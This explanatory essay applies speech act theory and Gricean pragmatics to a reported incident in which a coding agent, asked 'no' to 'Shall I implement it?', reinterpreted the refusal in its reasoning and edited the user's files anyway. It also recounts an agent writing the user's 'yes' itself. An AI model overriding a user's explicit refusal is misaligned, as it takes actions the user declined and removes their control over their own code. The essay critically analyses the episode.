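# What Invoking an AI Agent Implies About the User's Wishes

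## What happened when an agent asked, was told "no", and went ahead?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes actions as well as writing replies. A coding agent can read a programmer's files, change them and run commands on their machine. A user invokes an agent by opening a session, sending a message, calling a named tool or command, or switching the software to a different setting. Invoking an agent gives it some evidence about what the user wants, but users disagree about how much. On the action view, it signals that the user wants the agent to do something. On the availability view, it signals only that the user is ready to interact and that the agent should be ready too. The disagreement has little practical effect unless the user's words conflict with the invocation, as when someone invokes an agent and then says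 no.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it the user's messages, carries out the actions it requests and enforces limits on them. To edit a file, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the harness runs it. Users can also call some tools themselves. A session is one continuous conversation between user and agent, and the model's replies depend on what came earlier in it. In OpenCode, the harness in the case below, a user starts a new session by typing /new, according to the UCSB Library's workshop on the program.

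Harnesses also have modes, which determine what the agent may do. OpenCode's documentation describes two built-in modes. Build, the default, makes every tool available, while plan is a restricted mode for analysis and planning. According to a permissions table on the tutorial site Learn OpenCode, the agent in plan mode cannot edit source code but can write plan files and run shell commands. The user switches modes by pressing Tab or typing /agent, as Real Python's lesson *Planning a Refactor* shows.

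### The exchange

On 12 March 2026 a programmer with the handle breton posted a link on Hacker News, a discussion site for software developers, under the title "Shall I implement it? No". The link led to *Shall i implement it?*, a GitHub page where breton, under the handle bretonium (2026), showed the exchange and named the model as claude-opus-4-6. Within about an hour the post had 386 points and 152 comments, according to the copy of the thread on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News.

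Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was running in OpenCode. It had drawn up a plan for a change to breton's Python application and asked whether to implement it. breton typed "no", but the model implemented the plan.

breton later published an export of the whole session, and a commenter called cwillu copied the decisive passage into the thread. It is a reasoning trace, text that the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The label on the reply shows that the model was in build mode and took 6.7 seconds.

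The model began by correctly restating that the user, breton, had answered "no" to the question "Shall I implement it?". It then reinterpreted the "no" as an objection to being asked for permission, meaning "just do it, stop asking". It based this on "the context" without naming anything in particular. When it reread, it found a notice that OpenCode had inserted, "Your operational mode has changed from plan to build", along with a statement that the read-only restriction no longer applied. From this the model concluded that the user wanted the plan implemented without further questions, and it described the notice as confirmation.

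So the reinterpretation came before the evidence for it, and the evidence was weak. Another participant in the discussion traced the notice to OpenCode's source code. The harness adds it to the model's input if the session is now in build mode and an earlier reply came from plan mode. The wording does not depend on the user's message, so the model would have received the same text if breton had typed "yes" or asked an unrelated question. The notice showed that edits were now technically possible, but it could not help the model choose between two readings of "no".

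A reasoning trace is generated text, and it may leave out what actually led the model to act. It is still the best available account of the error, and its steps are clear enough to criticise.

### What nobody has settled

No one in the thread established who or what changed the mode. The switch must have come before the model's reply, since the reply carries the build label. sgillen guessed that breton had switched to build and then sent "no". Another participant wondered whether OpenCode might change mode by itself once a user accepts a plan. breton commented twice in the first hour or so but did not mention the switch.

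The cause of the switch affects how much the model could reasonably have inferred. If breton pressed Tab on purpose, the switch was an invocation in its own right and some evidence of a wish to build, at least until the "no" arrived. If breton's finger slipped, or the software changed the setting unprompted, the switch was no evidence of breton's wishes. The model could not tell from the notice which had happened, and it did not ask. ranyume made a related complaint, that the model had confused the user's words with text from the system.

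Other commenters suspected that an earlier instruction had led the agent to go ahead. serf pointed out that a screenshot doesn't show the rest of the conversation or the files the model has read, and that anyone could plant a misleading instruction there. BugsJustFindMe suggested, sarcastically, that breton might have told the agent to find reasons for treating "no" as "yes". On the GitHub page, edoardoo asked whether the context had told the agent to proceed without asking. breton answered both groups with a link to the full export. One commenter, reconnecting, reported reading about 4,000 lines of it but mentioned no such instruction. None appears in the model's reasoning either, although a standing order to stop asking would have been the obvious justification. An earlier instruction is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it can't be ruled out.

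One session also can't show how common the error is. On bretonium's page, ringe claimed to have seen the same reply word for word. In the Hacker News thread, bjackman described a different failure with the same result, in which the agent asks whether to go ahead, writes the user's "yes" itself and starts work. These are anecdotes from people the title attracted. As a partial explanation, arcanemachiner suggested that Anthropic had probably trained the model heavily for its own harness, Claude Code, which made a misreading inside OpenCode less surprising. The model is also no longer current. Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.8* lists four later Opus models, up to Opus 5.5.

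### How commenters divided

Some commenters thought the model's reading was defensible, or at least that breton had invited it. kfarr asked, "If you don't want something done, why are you calling it?" and compared doing so to phoning an intern to say that you want nothing. kfarr accepted that the harness should let users deny changes, but thought developers had clearly tuned the model to treat a request as a call for action.

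The comparison with the intern leaves out that breton had called the agent to get a plan, and the agent had already produced one. The call had therefore served its purpose before breton said "no" to the agent's own follow-up question. A closer comparison would be an intern who brings the draft of a letter, asks whether to post it, and hears "no".

BosunoB argued that a user who wanted the agent to stop could have left its question unanswered, so the model takes a reply as a sign that it should do something and searches the context to find out what. singron similarly reasoned that someone who wanted different work would say "no" and describe it, and someone who wanted no work would stay silent, so a bare "no" fits neither case. bpan, commenting on the GitHub page, agreed and added that agents are set up to respond to everything and cannot take a "no" and then do nothing.

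In a chat interface, sending any message runs the model, so even a refusal invokes the agent. Whether a user who could have stayed silent implies a wish for action by replying is a question about implicature, the things people convey without saying them. But bpan's factual claim is too strong. eallenOP replied with a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model, which gave a blank response under a custom style prompt and wrote "(no response)" without it. Both responses are close to doing nothing, and neither changes a file.

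breton had a short answer to kfarr: "Because i decided that i don't want this functionality. That's it." jmye described how ordinary that is. A user reads the plan, notices an omission and has second thoughts, or declines for any of a million other trivial reasons. On this account the call that began the session expressed no settled wish to have the code changed. It made the agent available for work that breton would judge step by step.

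Several people based the availability view on the agent's question. christoff12 wrote that asking a yes/no question "implies the ability to handle either choice", and layer8 wanted to know why the agent would ask if it was not prepared for a "no". This is a strong point because it doesn't depend on a general theory of what invocations mean. Whatever the earlier messages had implied, the agent treated implementation as undecided when it asked, and it had no reason to ask if the invocation had already settled the matter.

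wongarsu tried to meet this by denying that the question was really of the yes/no kind. In the coding agents wongarsu had in mind, the choice at this stage is between approving the plan and giving feedback on it, and a bare "no" gives the model nothing to act on. That may well describe the designers' intention. It would justify a further question about what to change, and it gives no support to carrying out the plan unchanged. The alternatives that others listed were all cheap. slopinthebag thought the agent could have offered to revise the plan or to help with something else, and keerthiko thought it could have dropped the plan and waited for a new prompt.

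GuinansEyebrows drew a comparison with Terraform, an older tool for managing servers and other infrastructure. Its "apply" command exists to make changes, but it still asks for confirmation before it runs, since conditions can shift between planning and execution. A person who types "apply" has expressed a wish for action about as plainly as a command allows, yet answering "no" at the prompt stops it. The example counts against the claim that the action view settles breton's case, because one can accept that invocation signals a wish for action and still deny that the wish survives a refusal.

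A smaller group put most of the blame on the mode switch. efitz observed that many coding agents treat a change of mode as an expression of intent. Cline, for example, does not ask for approval, because the user approves a plan by switching from planning to execution. efitz thought that, from the agent's side, breton had sent mixed signals. nubg likewise blamed the harness for giving the model contradictory instructions. This is a better defence of the model than the general argument from invocation, because a switch to build mode bears directly on building. But in Cline the switch takes the place of an answer, whereas this agent had asked a question and received an answer in words. If the two signals had really conflicted, the model could have told breton that the session was now in build mode and asked what to do next.

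### What the user wanted, what the user said and what the agent had the right to do

Much of the argument in the thread on frontpage went round in circles because the case runs three questions together.

One question is what breton wanted. Almost anything can serve as evidence of that, including the opening request, the mode, the wording of the reply, and the fact that there was a reply. The action and availability views differ on how much an invocation adds to this evidence. There is good reason for models to look beyond literal words here. Hansenq gave the example of asking an agent whether "we" can change a button from red to blue. This is formally a yes/no question, but the agent changes the button, which is what Hansenq wanted. vidarh, who had worked on a project that trained a model on human judgements of its answers, recalled that many prompts from real users were so broken that the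 rules called for something close to guesswork. Such training could plausibly encourage a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated. Here the guess was wrong, as breton's later comment confirms.

On its face, breton's "no" to "Shall I implement it?" was a refusal of the implementation. People can refuse something while half wanting it, or while wanting it next week after a colleague has looked at the code, so evidence about what breton wanted doesn't change what breton said. The first line of the model's reasoning correctly treated the answer as a refusal, but the model then abandoned that reading.

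In build mode, OpenCode would run the model's edits, so the agent was technically able to proceed. That doesn't establish that it had the right to, because a user can leave build mode on all day without agreeing to any particular change. verdverm called the episode dull and said that such failures are the reason for keeping a human in the loop. bonaldi replied that the human in this loop had said "no". verdverm answered that the harness should ask for confirmation at the tool call. That proposal concerns where software should enforce a refusal and doesn't settle whether the agent had breton's permission.

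The model treated what the software allowed as evidence of what breton wanted, then used that supposed wish to override what breton had said. Each step needs its own justification. Even a correct guess about the wish might not have been enough. A builder who rightly suspects that a client would love a new window still needs the client's agreement before cutting into the wall.

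## What kind of act is it to open a session or call a tool?

Opening a session, typing a message and changing a setting are different acts. Philosophers of language have a vocabulary for distinguishing them, much of it from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, whose 1955 Harvard lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin distinguished three acts in a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying a meaningful sentence. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, promising or asking. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as alarming someone or getting a window closed.

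The wording of a message often leaves its illocutionary act open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers call the difference between these readings a difference in illocutionary force. Similarly, a programmer who types "The login test is failing" to a coding agent may be supplying background or asking for a repair. If the agent then rewrites the login page, that is a result of the message and can't show which the programmer meant.

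### What a request needs

The American philosopher John Searle developed Austin's ideas and called attempts to get a hearer to do something directives. Requests and orders both belong to this class. Searle gave four conditions for a request, which the University of Mosul's *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), a handout for students, takes from a paper of 1975:

- Propositional content: the speaker predicates a future act of the hearer.
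- Preparatory: the hearer is able to perform the act.
- Sincerity: the speaker wants the hearer to perform it.
- Essential: the utterance counts as an attempt by the speaker to get the hearer to perform it.

The sincerity condition is most relevant to the dispute about invocation. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, holds that anyone who requests an act expresses a desire for it, even if the desire is feigned. That is why it sounds odd to say "I'm asking you to fix this, and I don't want you to". So the action view is right about any invocation that is a request, but only for the act requested, and a user who asks for a plan expresses a desire only for the plan.

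Searle also sorts speech acts by direction of fit, using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and the two lists end up identical. If the man buys pork chops instead of the bacon on his list, he can't fix the mistake by changing the list, whereas the detective can fix a wrong entry by correcting it. Requests are like the shopper's list because the world is supposed to change to match the words, while statements are like the detective's because the words are supposed to match the world. OpenCode's notice of the mode change in breton's session was a statement, since it was already true before the model did anything.

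### Five invocations compared

The table applies Searle's conditions to five common ways of bringing an agent into play.

| Invocation | Future act of the agent that it specifies | Does it express a wish for that act? | Nearest kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an empty session | None | No | Summons |
| Typing a question | Giving an answer | Yes | Request for information |
| Typing an instruction | The act described | Yes | Request or order |
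| Calling a named command | Whatever the command's definition specifies | Yes, if the user knows the definition | Request in a fixed form |
| Switching mode | None | Only by prior arrangement | Grant of permission |

An empty session does not meet the content condition because the user has not named an act. In most harnesses, the model receives nothing until the user types.

Searle groups asking with requesting and ordering because all three express a desire. A question expresses a desire for an answer, so an agent that replies "Yes, the function handles empty input" has done everything the user literally asked for. An instruction such as "Rename this function" meets all four conditions for a request if the agent can edit the file. In read-only mode, the request fails the preparatory condition because the agent can't make the edit, although the user's wish is just as clear.

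When a user types a named command, the command's definition specifies the request. Typing a command that runs the tests can therefore be as clear a request as a whole sentence, but the user has asked only for what the definition covers. For example, a user who types OpenCode's /new has asked for a fresh session, not for any work from the agent. A user who misremembers what a command does will appear to request something they don't want.

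Mode switches are the hardest case. Switching to build mode makes the preparatory condition true by allowing edits, but it doesn't affect the other three conditions. Similarly, handing someone the keys to a car makes it possible for them to drive, and usually implies that they may, but it doesn't ask them to drive anywhere, so they are free not to. How far such a permission extends is a question of authority, which speech act theory alone doesn't settle.

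A switch can still amount to a request in the right circumstances, because speech acts don't need words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who looks at a watch only to learn the time with someone who does it to tell a companion that they should leave, and only the second is communicating. Pressing Tab could likewise be housekeeping or a way of telling the agent to begin, depending on what the user means by it and what the two sides have arranged beforehand.

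### Opening a session as a summons

People have ways of getting someone's attention before saying what they want. Schegloff (1968), in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, studied about 500 recorded phone calls to and from the complaint desk of a police department in the American Midwest. In all but one, the person who answered spoke first. In the exception, the police called the Red Cross, someone picked up but said nothing for a second, and then the caller said "Hello". Schegloff explained both cases by treating the ring as a summons, which calls for an answer. When none came, the caller summoned again. Calling someone's name across a room, tapping their shoulder and saying "Excuse me" work the same way.

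A summons and its answer can't properly make up a whole conversation. The person who summoned is obliged to speak again, and the person who answered is obliged to listen. Even someone who no longer wants anything has to say so, as in "Sam?" "Yeah?" "Oh, never mind". People who phone a shop to find out whether it is open often still ask, even though they learned the answer when someone picked up.

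Both views of invocation can draw on this analysis. Schegloff says the exchange establishes that each party is ready to interact with the other, which is close to the availability view. He distinguishes this readiness from mere presence, which a lifted receiver already shows, and from commitment to interact, which goes further. The answer also tends to be an open question such as "What?", and the person who asks it may have little idea what will follow.

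Defenders of the action view can reply that a summons is always preliminary to something. If nobody properly calls another person and then stops, the call is evidence that the caller has a reason, which supports kfarr's comparison with phoning an intern up to a point. But the caller must supply the reason, and it might be a piece of news, a question or a change of mind. A waiter who is called to a table can infer that the diners want something, but not what they want. The availability view is therefore stronger for an empty session.

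Most later messages in a session aren't new calls in the conversational sense, though each one is technically a new invocation of the agent. Schegloff observes that once someone has answered a summons, the caller can't go on summoning them. The two are already in conversation, and what each says next gets its role from what came before. breton's "no" answered a question, and it went to an agent whose attention breton already had.

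Schegloff also contrasts summonses with prearranged signals, such as calling a player's name to show that it is their turn. The caller doesn't have to say anything more, because both sides already know what should follow. This is the best model for a mode switch that means "go ahead", as Cline's users can rely on its switch to mean. In a harness where the switch only changes which edits are allowed, the agent has to learn in some other way what the user wants next.

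### Wake words

Smart speakers offer a test of this analysis on machines, since a user has to say a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" before the device will process a command. The linguist Tim Hector (2025) examined 133 dialogues between a single user and a smart speaker in *Schlussbetrachtung*, the closing chapter of a German study of such devices in the home. Hector calls the naming and recognition of the wake word "Invokation" and finds that people perform it as a summons. The device responds by lighting up, much as a person might by turning round. The user then says what they want, and the device speaks or acts.

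In this pattern, the invocation and the request are separate steps, and only the request has content. The wake word activates the device, which then treats whatever comes next as input. Users have to repeat the wake word for each new input, so here the technical invocation and the conversational summons coincide.

After invoking a device, users sometimes tell it to do less. In every household Hector studied, people regularly said "Stop" to end a spoken reply, music or some other activity, and the device complied. In eight cases a user interrupted the device with the wake word and a new command. Each time the device stopped talking, and the new command replaced the old one. "Stop" is still a directive, but these users had an ordinary reason to call on a machine whose activity they no longer wanted. This is evidence against assuming that a call must be a request for more work.

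Albert and Hamann (2021), in *Putting wake words to bed*, are more sceptical about the likeness to conversation. They argue that a wake word imitates a summons but functions as "little more than a button-push". Users nevertheless vary its intonation as though calling a particular person in a particular situation. If that is right, the device registers the person's social act only as a change of state. Something similar happens in a coding agent when a harness reduces a user's action to a standard notice.

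The wake word's designers had a narrower purpose, which was to separate commands from general speech. In *What wake words do*, the legal scholar James Parker traces the wake word to a 2012 patent from a shell company belonging to Amazon. The patent describes a device that picks up the question "What is the time?" but can't determine whether the speaker is addressing it or someone else in the room. The wake word shows that the user is addressing the device, which is rarely in doubt with a coding agent. The words that follow show what the user wants.

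### Questions that are also requests

A literal reader can still misunderstand the words that follow. In the Hacker News thread, Hansenq gives the example "Can we change the button from red to blue?" Read literally, the question needs only a "Yes", but most people who type it want the button changed to blue.

According to the University of Mosul handout, Searle explains that such utterances have two forces. The literal force comes from a rule of the language, and the hearer infers the other from further information. The standard example is "Can you pass the salt?" The speaker asks whether the hearer is able to pass it, but the answer is obvious, so the question would be pointless if the speaker meant nothing more. A request also depends on the hearer being able to carry it out, so the hearer concludes that the speaker is raising that condition in order to make the request.

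The same reasoning applies to the button. Any coding agent can change a colour, so there would be little point in asking only whether it can. The "we" complicates this, because the user may want to know whether the company's design rules permit blue. The larger the change, the more likely the user wants an answer first. An engineer might sensibly ask "Can we move the database to another provider?" with no intention of moving anything that day. As a rough test, an agent can consider whether the literal question is worth asking. If it is, the user may want only an answer.

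Indirect requests show that an agent that took every message literally would be a poor agent, but they don't show that invocation by itself conveys a wish for action. The user in Hansenq's example names the act, the object and the new colour, so the agent infers only that the message is a request. The mechanism doesn't help with breton's reply either. Someone making an indirect request typically asks about or affirms one of the conditions for requesting, as in "I'd like the button to be blue", whereas a "no" to "Shall I implement it?" denies that the speaker wants the thing done.

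### What people type

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) examines how often real messages are requests by classifying 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Šekrst and Karlić labelled a first batch by hand, had two language models label the corpus, and then checked and corrected the labels themselves.

| Type of prompt | 2023 | 2025 |
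|---|---|---|
| Directives, as a share of all prompts | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Questions seeking information, as a share of directives | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Imperatives, as a share of directives | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Indirect directives, as a share of directives | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| Act left implicit, as a share of directives that set a task | 37.1% | 52.0% |

The indirect directives include statements ("I need this song translated"), "Can you…" questions, sentence fragments, and pasted text or code with no instruction. "Can you…" questions fell from 24.8% to 12.4% of indirect directives, while fragments and pasted material together grew from 23.8% to 40.0%. By 2025, more than half of the prompts that set a task didn't name the act the user wanted. Šekrst and Karlić infer that users have come to trust the system to work out what they want, though they add that the people using ChatGPT also changed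 between the two years.

The 98% shows that people seldom write to a chatbot just to be sociable. But it supports the action view less than it seems to, because nearly a third of the directives in 2025 were questions seeking information, for which the requested act is an answer. An agent that altered files in response to them would be doing something the user hadn't asked for.

The way the study sorts prompts also inflates the figure. Its scheme has only two top-level categories, directives and phatic prompts (greetings, thanks and other social remarks). The labelling instructions treat everything that isn't mainly social as non-phatic, so a bare "no" in reply to the system's question would presumably be labelled a directive. The scheme has no category for refusing, permitting or answering, so it can't show whether a message like breton's is a request for action.

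The study has other limits. People choose which conversations to share, Šekrst and Karlić calculated no statistic for how well the annotators agreed, and a corpus of messages contains no empty sessions or mode switches. The study also concerns users without technical training. Šekrst and Karlić think that technical users, who are most likely to run coding agents, are moving towards longer and more explicit prompts. The finding about implicit acts is the more useful one for agent design. If half of all task requests leave the act unstated, an agent has to infer a lot to do its job, and it will form a habit of inference that it also applies to messages that ask for nothing.

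### Can anyone make a request to a machine?

All of this assumes that users perform speech acts towards software, which can be disputed. Keith Allan's *Meaning and speech acts* describes a speaker as intending "a person in earshot" to recognise that the speaker wants him or her to be the hearer. A language model isn't a person, and philosophers disagree about whether it recognises anything. Some speech acts also need the right response from the hearer, which Austin called uptake. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you can't bet $100 on an election unless somebody accepts the bet.

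A request has fewer requirements than a bet. Searle's essential condition for a request is that it be an attempt to get something done, and attempts can fail. Someone who calls "Could you close the window?" into a room that turns out to be empty has still tried to get the window closed, and what they wanted is clear. Someone who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep has promised nothing, however many people are listening, because they didn't intend to promise. We can therefore classify an invocation by what the user intended and what the words or keystrokes count as under the interface's conventions, without settling whether the model understands them.

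Studies of smart speakers support the weaker claim that people treat machines as addressees when it suits them. Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023), in *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, recorded eight households and argue that users ascribe agency to a device and withdraw it as the situation changes. In one recording, a man asks Alexa to tell a joke to his father-in-law, whom he names. The device couldn't tailor a joke to the guest, and the researchers suspect that the man was really performing for his father-in-law. Hector found that the device's standing as a participant was fragile, with users switching abruptly from talking to it to talking about it. This doesn't make the device a hearer in Allan's sense, but it shows that people use the ordinary forms of summons and request, with recognisable purposes, towards things they know to be machines.

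This analysis depends on the user's intentions, so if breton didn't mean to switch modes during the session, the switch was neither a request nor a grant of permission, even if the harness reported it accurately.

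## What does an invocation imply, and can the user cancel it?

A user who opens an empty session hasn't asked for any action, and one who requests a plan has asked only for the plan. The action view therefore has to rest on more than what users say when they call an agent. Its natural support is implicature. When kfarr asked why anyone would call an agent and want nothing done, the question relied on such an inference: people call for a reason, so a call conveys a wish.

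### Grice's maxims

The standard theory of such inferences comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, however loose. Each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Grice calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into maxims under four headings:

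- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Implicatures arise because listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner". The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes it is probably open, although the passer-by hasn't said so.

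Grice saw talking as one kind of purposeful, rational behaviour, and found counterparts of his conversational maxims in other activities. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later.

These examples extend the theory to invocations made with a keystroke. They also apply to the agent's edits, which are contributions to a shared task. An agent that implements a plan while the user is still considering it acts too early, like the helper who passes the oven cloth during the mixing.

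### Deriving the action view

According to Grice, a hearer must be able to back up a conversational implicature with an argument, even if the hearer grasped it intuitively. This requirement is known as calculability. For invocation, the argument might go like this:

1. The user has called the agent.
2. Calling it costs the user something, if only some typing and a wait.
3. A cooperative user would not pay that cost for nothing.
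4. The user expects the agent to be able to work this out, and has done nothing to prevent the conclusion.
5. So the user wants something.

This argument is sensible and its conclusion is usually true, but the "something" could be an answer, a plan or a conversation. The argument would support the action view only if people called agents solely to get things changed. That is false, since many of the prompts Šekrst and Karlić studied asked only for information.

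Grice allows for this vagueness. When several explanations would each make sense of what a speaker did, and there may be others, the speaker implicates only that one or another of them holds. An agent that has worked out only that "the user wants an answer, or a plan, or a change, or something else" has no basis yet for choosing the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this indeterminacy as a problem for theories like Grice's, along with their tendency to predict too many implicatures.

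Context can shorten the list, but Grice counts only facts that are available to both parties, and that both know or assume are available. OpenCode's notice of the mode change didn't clearly meet this condition, because the model had no way to determine whether breton had noticed the switch.

The inference may not even be an implicature. Grice defines a conversational implicature as something a person conveys by saying something, or by making as if to say it. A user who opens an empty session has said nothing and may not be trying to tell the agent anything. In that case the agent is inferring something from the user's behaviour, much as people infer rain from a wet umbrella.

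The distinction affects what a user can do by later saying "no", because a speaker can cancel an implicature but can only outweigh evidence with other evidence. This does little to support the action view, since a user's direct answer about a particular change is normally much better evidence of what they want than the fact that they once called the agent.

### Can the user cancel it?

Speakers can cancel conversational implicatures. *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test* (Blome-Tillmann, 2008) quotes Grice's test for an implicature that p, which is whether the speaker can acceptably add "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p". The passer-by could have said "There is a garage round the corner, but it shut an hour ago". Circumstances can also prevent an implicature from arising. For example, a programmer who opens a session only to check that an update installed properly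 hasn't implied a wish for any work.

A user can naturally write, "Draft a plan for the new search page, but don't build anything." So if asking for a plan suggests that the user would like it carried out, the user can cancel that suggestion. They can't cancel the implication that they want the plan itself.

A user can cancel the implicature most plainly with an explicit "no". In Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature, the hearer must be able to think that the speaker "has done nothing to stop me thinking that q". Here q is "the user wants this plan implemented". Once breton had answered "no" to "Shall I implement it?", that condition was no longer true. The "no" doesn't cancel the weaker conclusion that breton had wanted something when the session began, but the plan had already met that wish.

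The philosopher Matthew Weiner argued in 2006 that speakers can't always cancel an implicature. In his example, which Blome-Tillmann quotes, Alice is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train. Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room for someone else, then adds, "Not that you should make room, I'm just curious". This has the form of a cancellation, but Sarah is still telling Alice to move, and more rudely than before.

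Blome-Tillmann accepts the example and proposes a weaker test: a conversational implicature must be explicitly cancellable in some context, though not necessarily the speaker's own. To show that Sarah's remark passes, he moves the scene to a spaceship, where Sarah is secretly testing a tractor beam meant to pin Alice to her seats. When Alice asks why she should make room, this time Sarah successfully cancels the implicature by apologising, explaining the test and saying she didn't mean to imply that Alice should move.

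Colonna Dahlman's *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* (2013) defends Grice's original claim. She argues that Weiner has shown only that an implicature survives when the speaker doesn't intend to cancel it.

Weiner's example doesn't support the action view. Sarah's disclaimer reinforces her demand instead of cancelling it because nobody would believe the disclaimer. Idle curiosity about whether Alice is able to move would be absurd on a crowded train, so Alice takes the remark as ironic. A programmer could quite believably turn down a plan, so the example doesn't justify reading breton's "no" as reinforcing a demand to get on with the work, which is roughly how the model read it.

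A user could still say "no" ironically. If a user had typed "just build it" three times and the agent asked again, an exasperated "no" might well mean "stop asking". But the evidence for that reading would be the three instructions, and the call that opened the session would add almost none. Blome-Tillmann's weaker test also allows for implicatures that a speaker can't cancel in a particular setting. Someone who claims to have found one should be able to identify what in the setting makes the cancellation unbelievable, and the model's only support was "the context". If Colonna Dahlman is right, the answer depends on whether breton meant to cancel, and breton's later comment leaves little doubt that this was the intention.

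Lauer's *Mandatory implicatures in Gricean pragmatics* may offer the action view more support. Lauer rejects the idea that speakers can always deny an implicature, and argues that some implicatures are so robust that a remark sounds wrong when everyone knows its implicature is false. If calling an agent carried a mandatory implicature that the user wants action, it should sound wrong to ask for a plan and then decline to have it carried out. It doesn't, just as it doesn't sound wrong to ask a builder for a quotation and then turn it down. The best candidate for a mandatory implicature is the weaker one that the caller wanted something, since it would be odd to call an agent and insist that you never wanted anything from it.

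### If the user wanted nothing, why reply?

BosunoB and singron made a sharper argument in the Hacker News thread, because theirs concerns the reply rather than the original call. If silence would have been enough to stop the work, a bare "no" must mean something more.

This resembles the reasoning in one of Grice's examples. A teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Grice argues that the teacher can't be refusing to cooperate, because then "why write at all?" The teacher also can't be ignorant of the pupil's ability, since the candidate is the teacher's pupil. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and is reluctant to put it in writing.

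The reader of that letter looks for a hidden meaning because the letter leaves out the candidate's philosophy, which anyone hiring a philosopher needs to know about. That omission breaks the maxim of Quantity. breton's "no" has no such gap, because it directly answers the agent's yes/no question. It is relevant, supplies the information requested, and is as brief as an answer can be. Remarks that break no maxim can also carry implicatures. The one about the garage does, because the driver has to assume that the garage may be open to see why the passer-by mentioned it. The agent doesn't need any further assumption to see why a user would answer its question.

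Silence also conveys less than the argument assumes. If a user doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether they have refused or just stepped away, and its question remains open. A "no" answers the question and leaves a record. If the user returns an hour later and types "Now fix the login page", the transcript shows that they rejected the earlier plan. A "no" may also invite another proposal, as when a diner declines the fish a waiter suggests but stays at the table.

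Ordinary manners are another reason to reply. Grice observes that people doing something together usually understand that it should continue until both are willing to stop, and that "you do not just shove off". He considered basing his whole theory on such quasi-contractual understandings, but decided that they fit quarrels and letter writing badly. They fit two people mending a car well enough, which is closer to a coding session. Someone used to answering questions will probably answer an agent's too, especially if the answer is only two letters long. A reply that takes so little effort reveals very little about what the user wants.

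Even if every reply does ask for something, the agent knows only that the user wants an acknowledgement, a revised plan, a different task or the original plan carried out. The user has just ruled out the last of these, which is the one the model chose, so the argument from silence leaves only the other three.

### When nobody objects

Agents often act on things a user never stated, and much of the time they are right to. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1979), describes how conversations allow for this by comparing them to baseball games with a running score. A conversation's score includes what the participants take for granted, what they have planned and what they may do. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and walking there doesn't change the count to four. A conversation's score, however, can change to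 fit what someone says. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who didn't know that Fred had children, they normally start taking it for granted that he has. Lewis calls this accommodation.

In accommodation, the new assumption is accepted only if the hearers "tacitly acquiesce". Someone can block a remark about the king of France, for example, by saying "But France has three kings!"

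Plans work the same way. Lewis imagines two people plotting to steal plutonium. One says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate", and the plan now includes a getaway car, even if nobody had mentioned one before. The other can keep the car out of the plan by asking, "Wouldn't we do better with mopeds?"

A defender of the action view could say that a user who asks for a plan assumes the agent will carry it out, and that the agent may accommodate this assumption without comment. This is a better basis for the view than the argument from cost, and it is often a fair reading of the request. But on Lewis's account, the assumption lapses if someone objects. If a question about mopeds counts as an objection, so does a user saying not to carry out the plan.

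The account also helps explain why a user would bother to reply. If the agent already assumes it will implement the plan, it could take silence for agreement, so a user who disagrees has good reason to speak up.

A bare "no" doesn't reject everything a question assumes. Suppose the agent had asked, "When I implement this, shall I run the tests first?" A user who answered "no" would have turned down the tests but could seem to have accepted the implementation. The agent would then have some excuse for going ahead, although its own wording would have caused the confusion. The actual question, "Shall I implement it?", assumes only that there is a plan to implement. breton's answer didn't dispute that, but it did reject the proposal to implement the plan.

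Lewis also separates making a plan from expecting to carry it out. His plotters might be planning the theft only to show that the plant needs better security, and could say "I'm glad I won't really do that" halfway through. Programmers likewise ask for plans to find out how large a change would be, or whether it is worth making. Planners can reconsider even the parts of a plan that seemed definite, so an early assumption that the work would go ahead doesn't bind the user later.

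Events, as well as words, can change the conversational score. Lewis notes that when something conspicuous happens during a conversation, the participants immediately take for granted that it happened. So once both parties have noticed a mode switch, they can take it for granted, but only as a change in what the agent is able to do.

In *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, Ball (2018) concludes from the theory that what people say depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. If something similar holds for invocations, the user's later answers help settle what the user took for granted when invoking the agent, and an agent that treats the invocation as final decides this too early.

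### Do models recover what users imply, and do users want them to?

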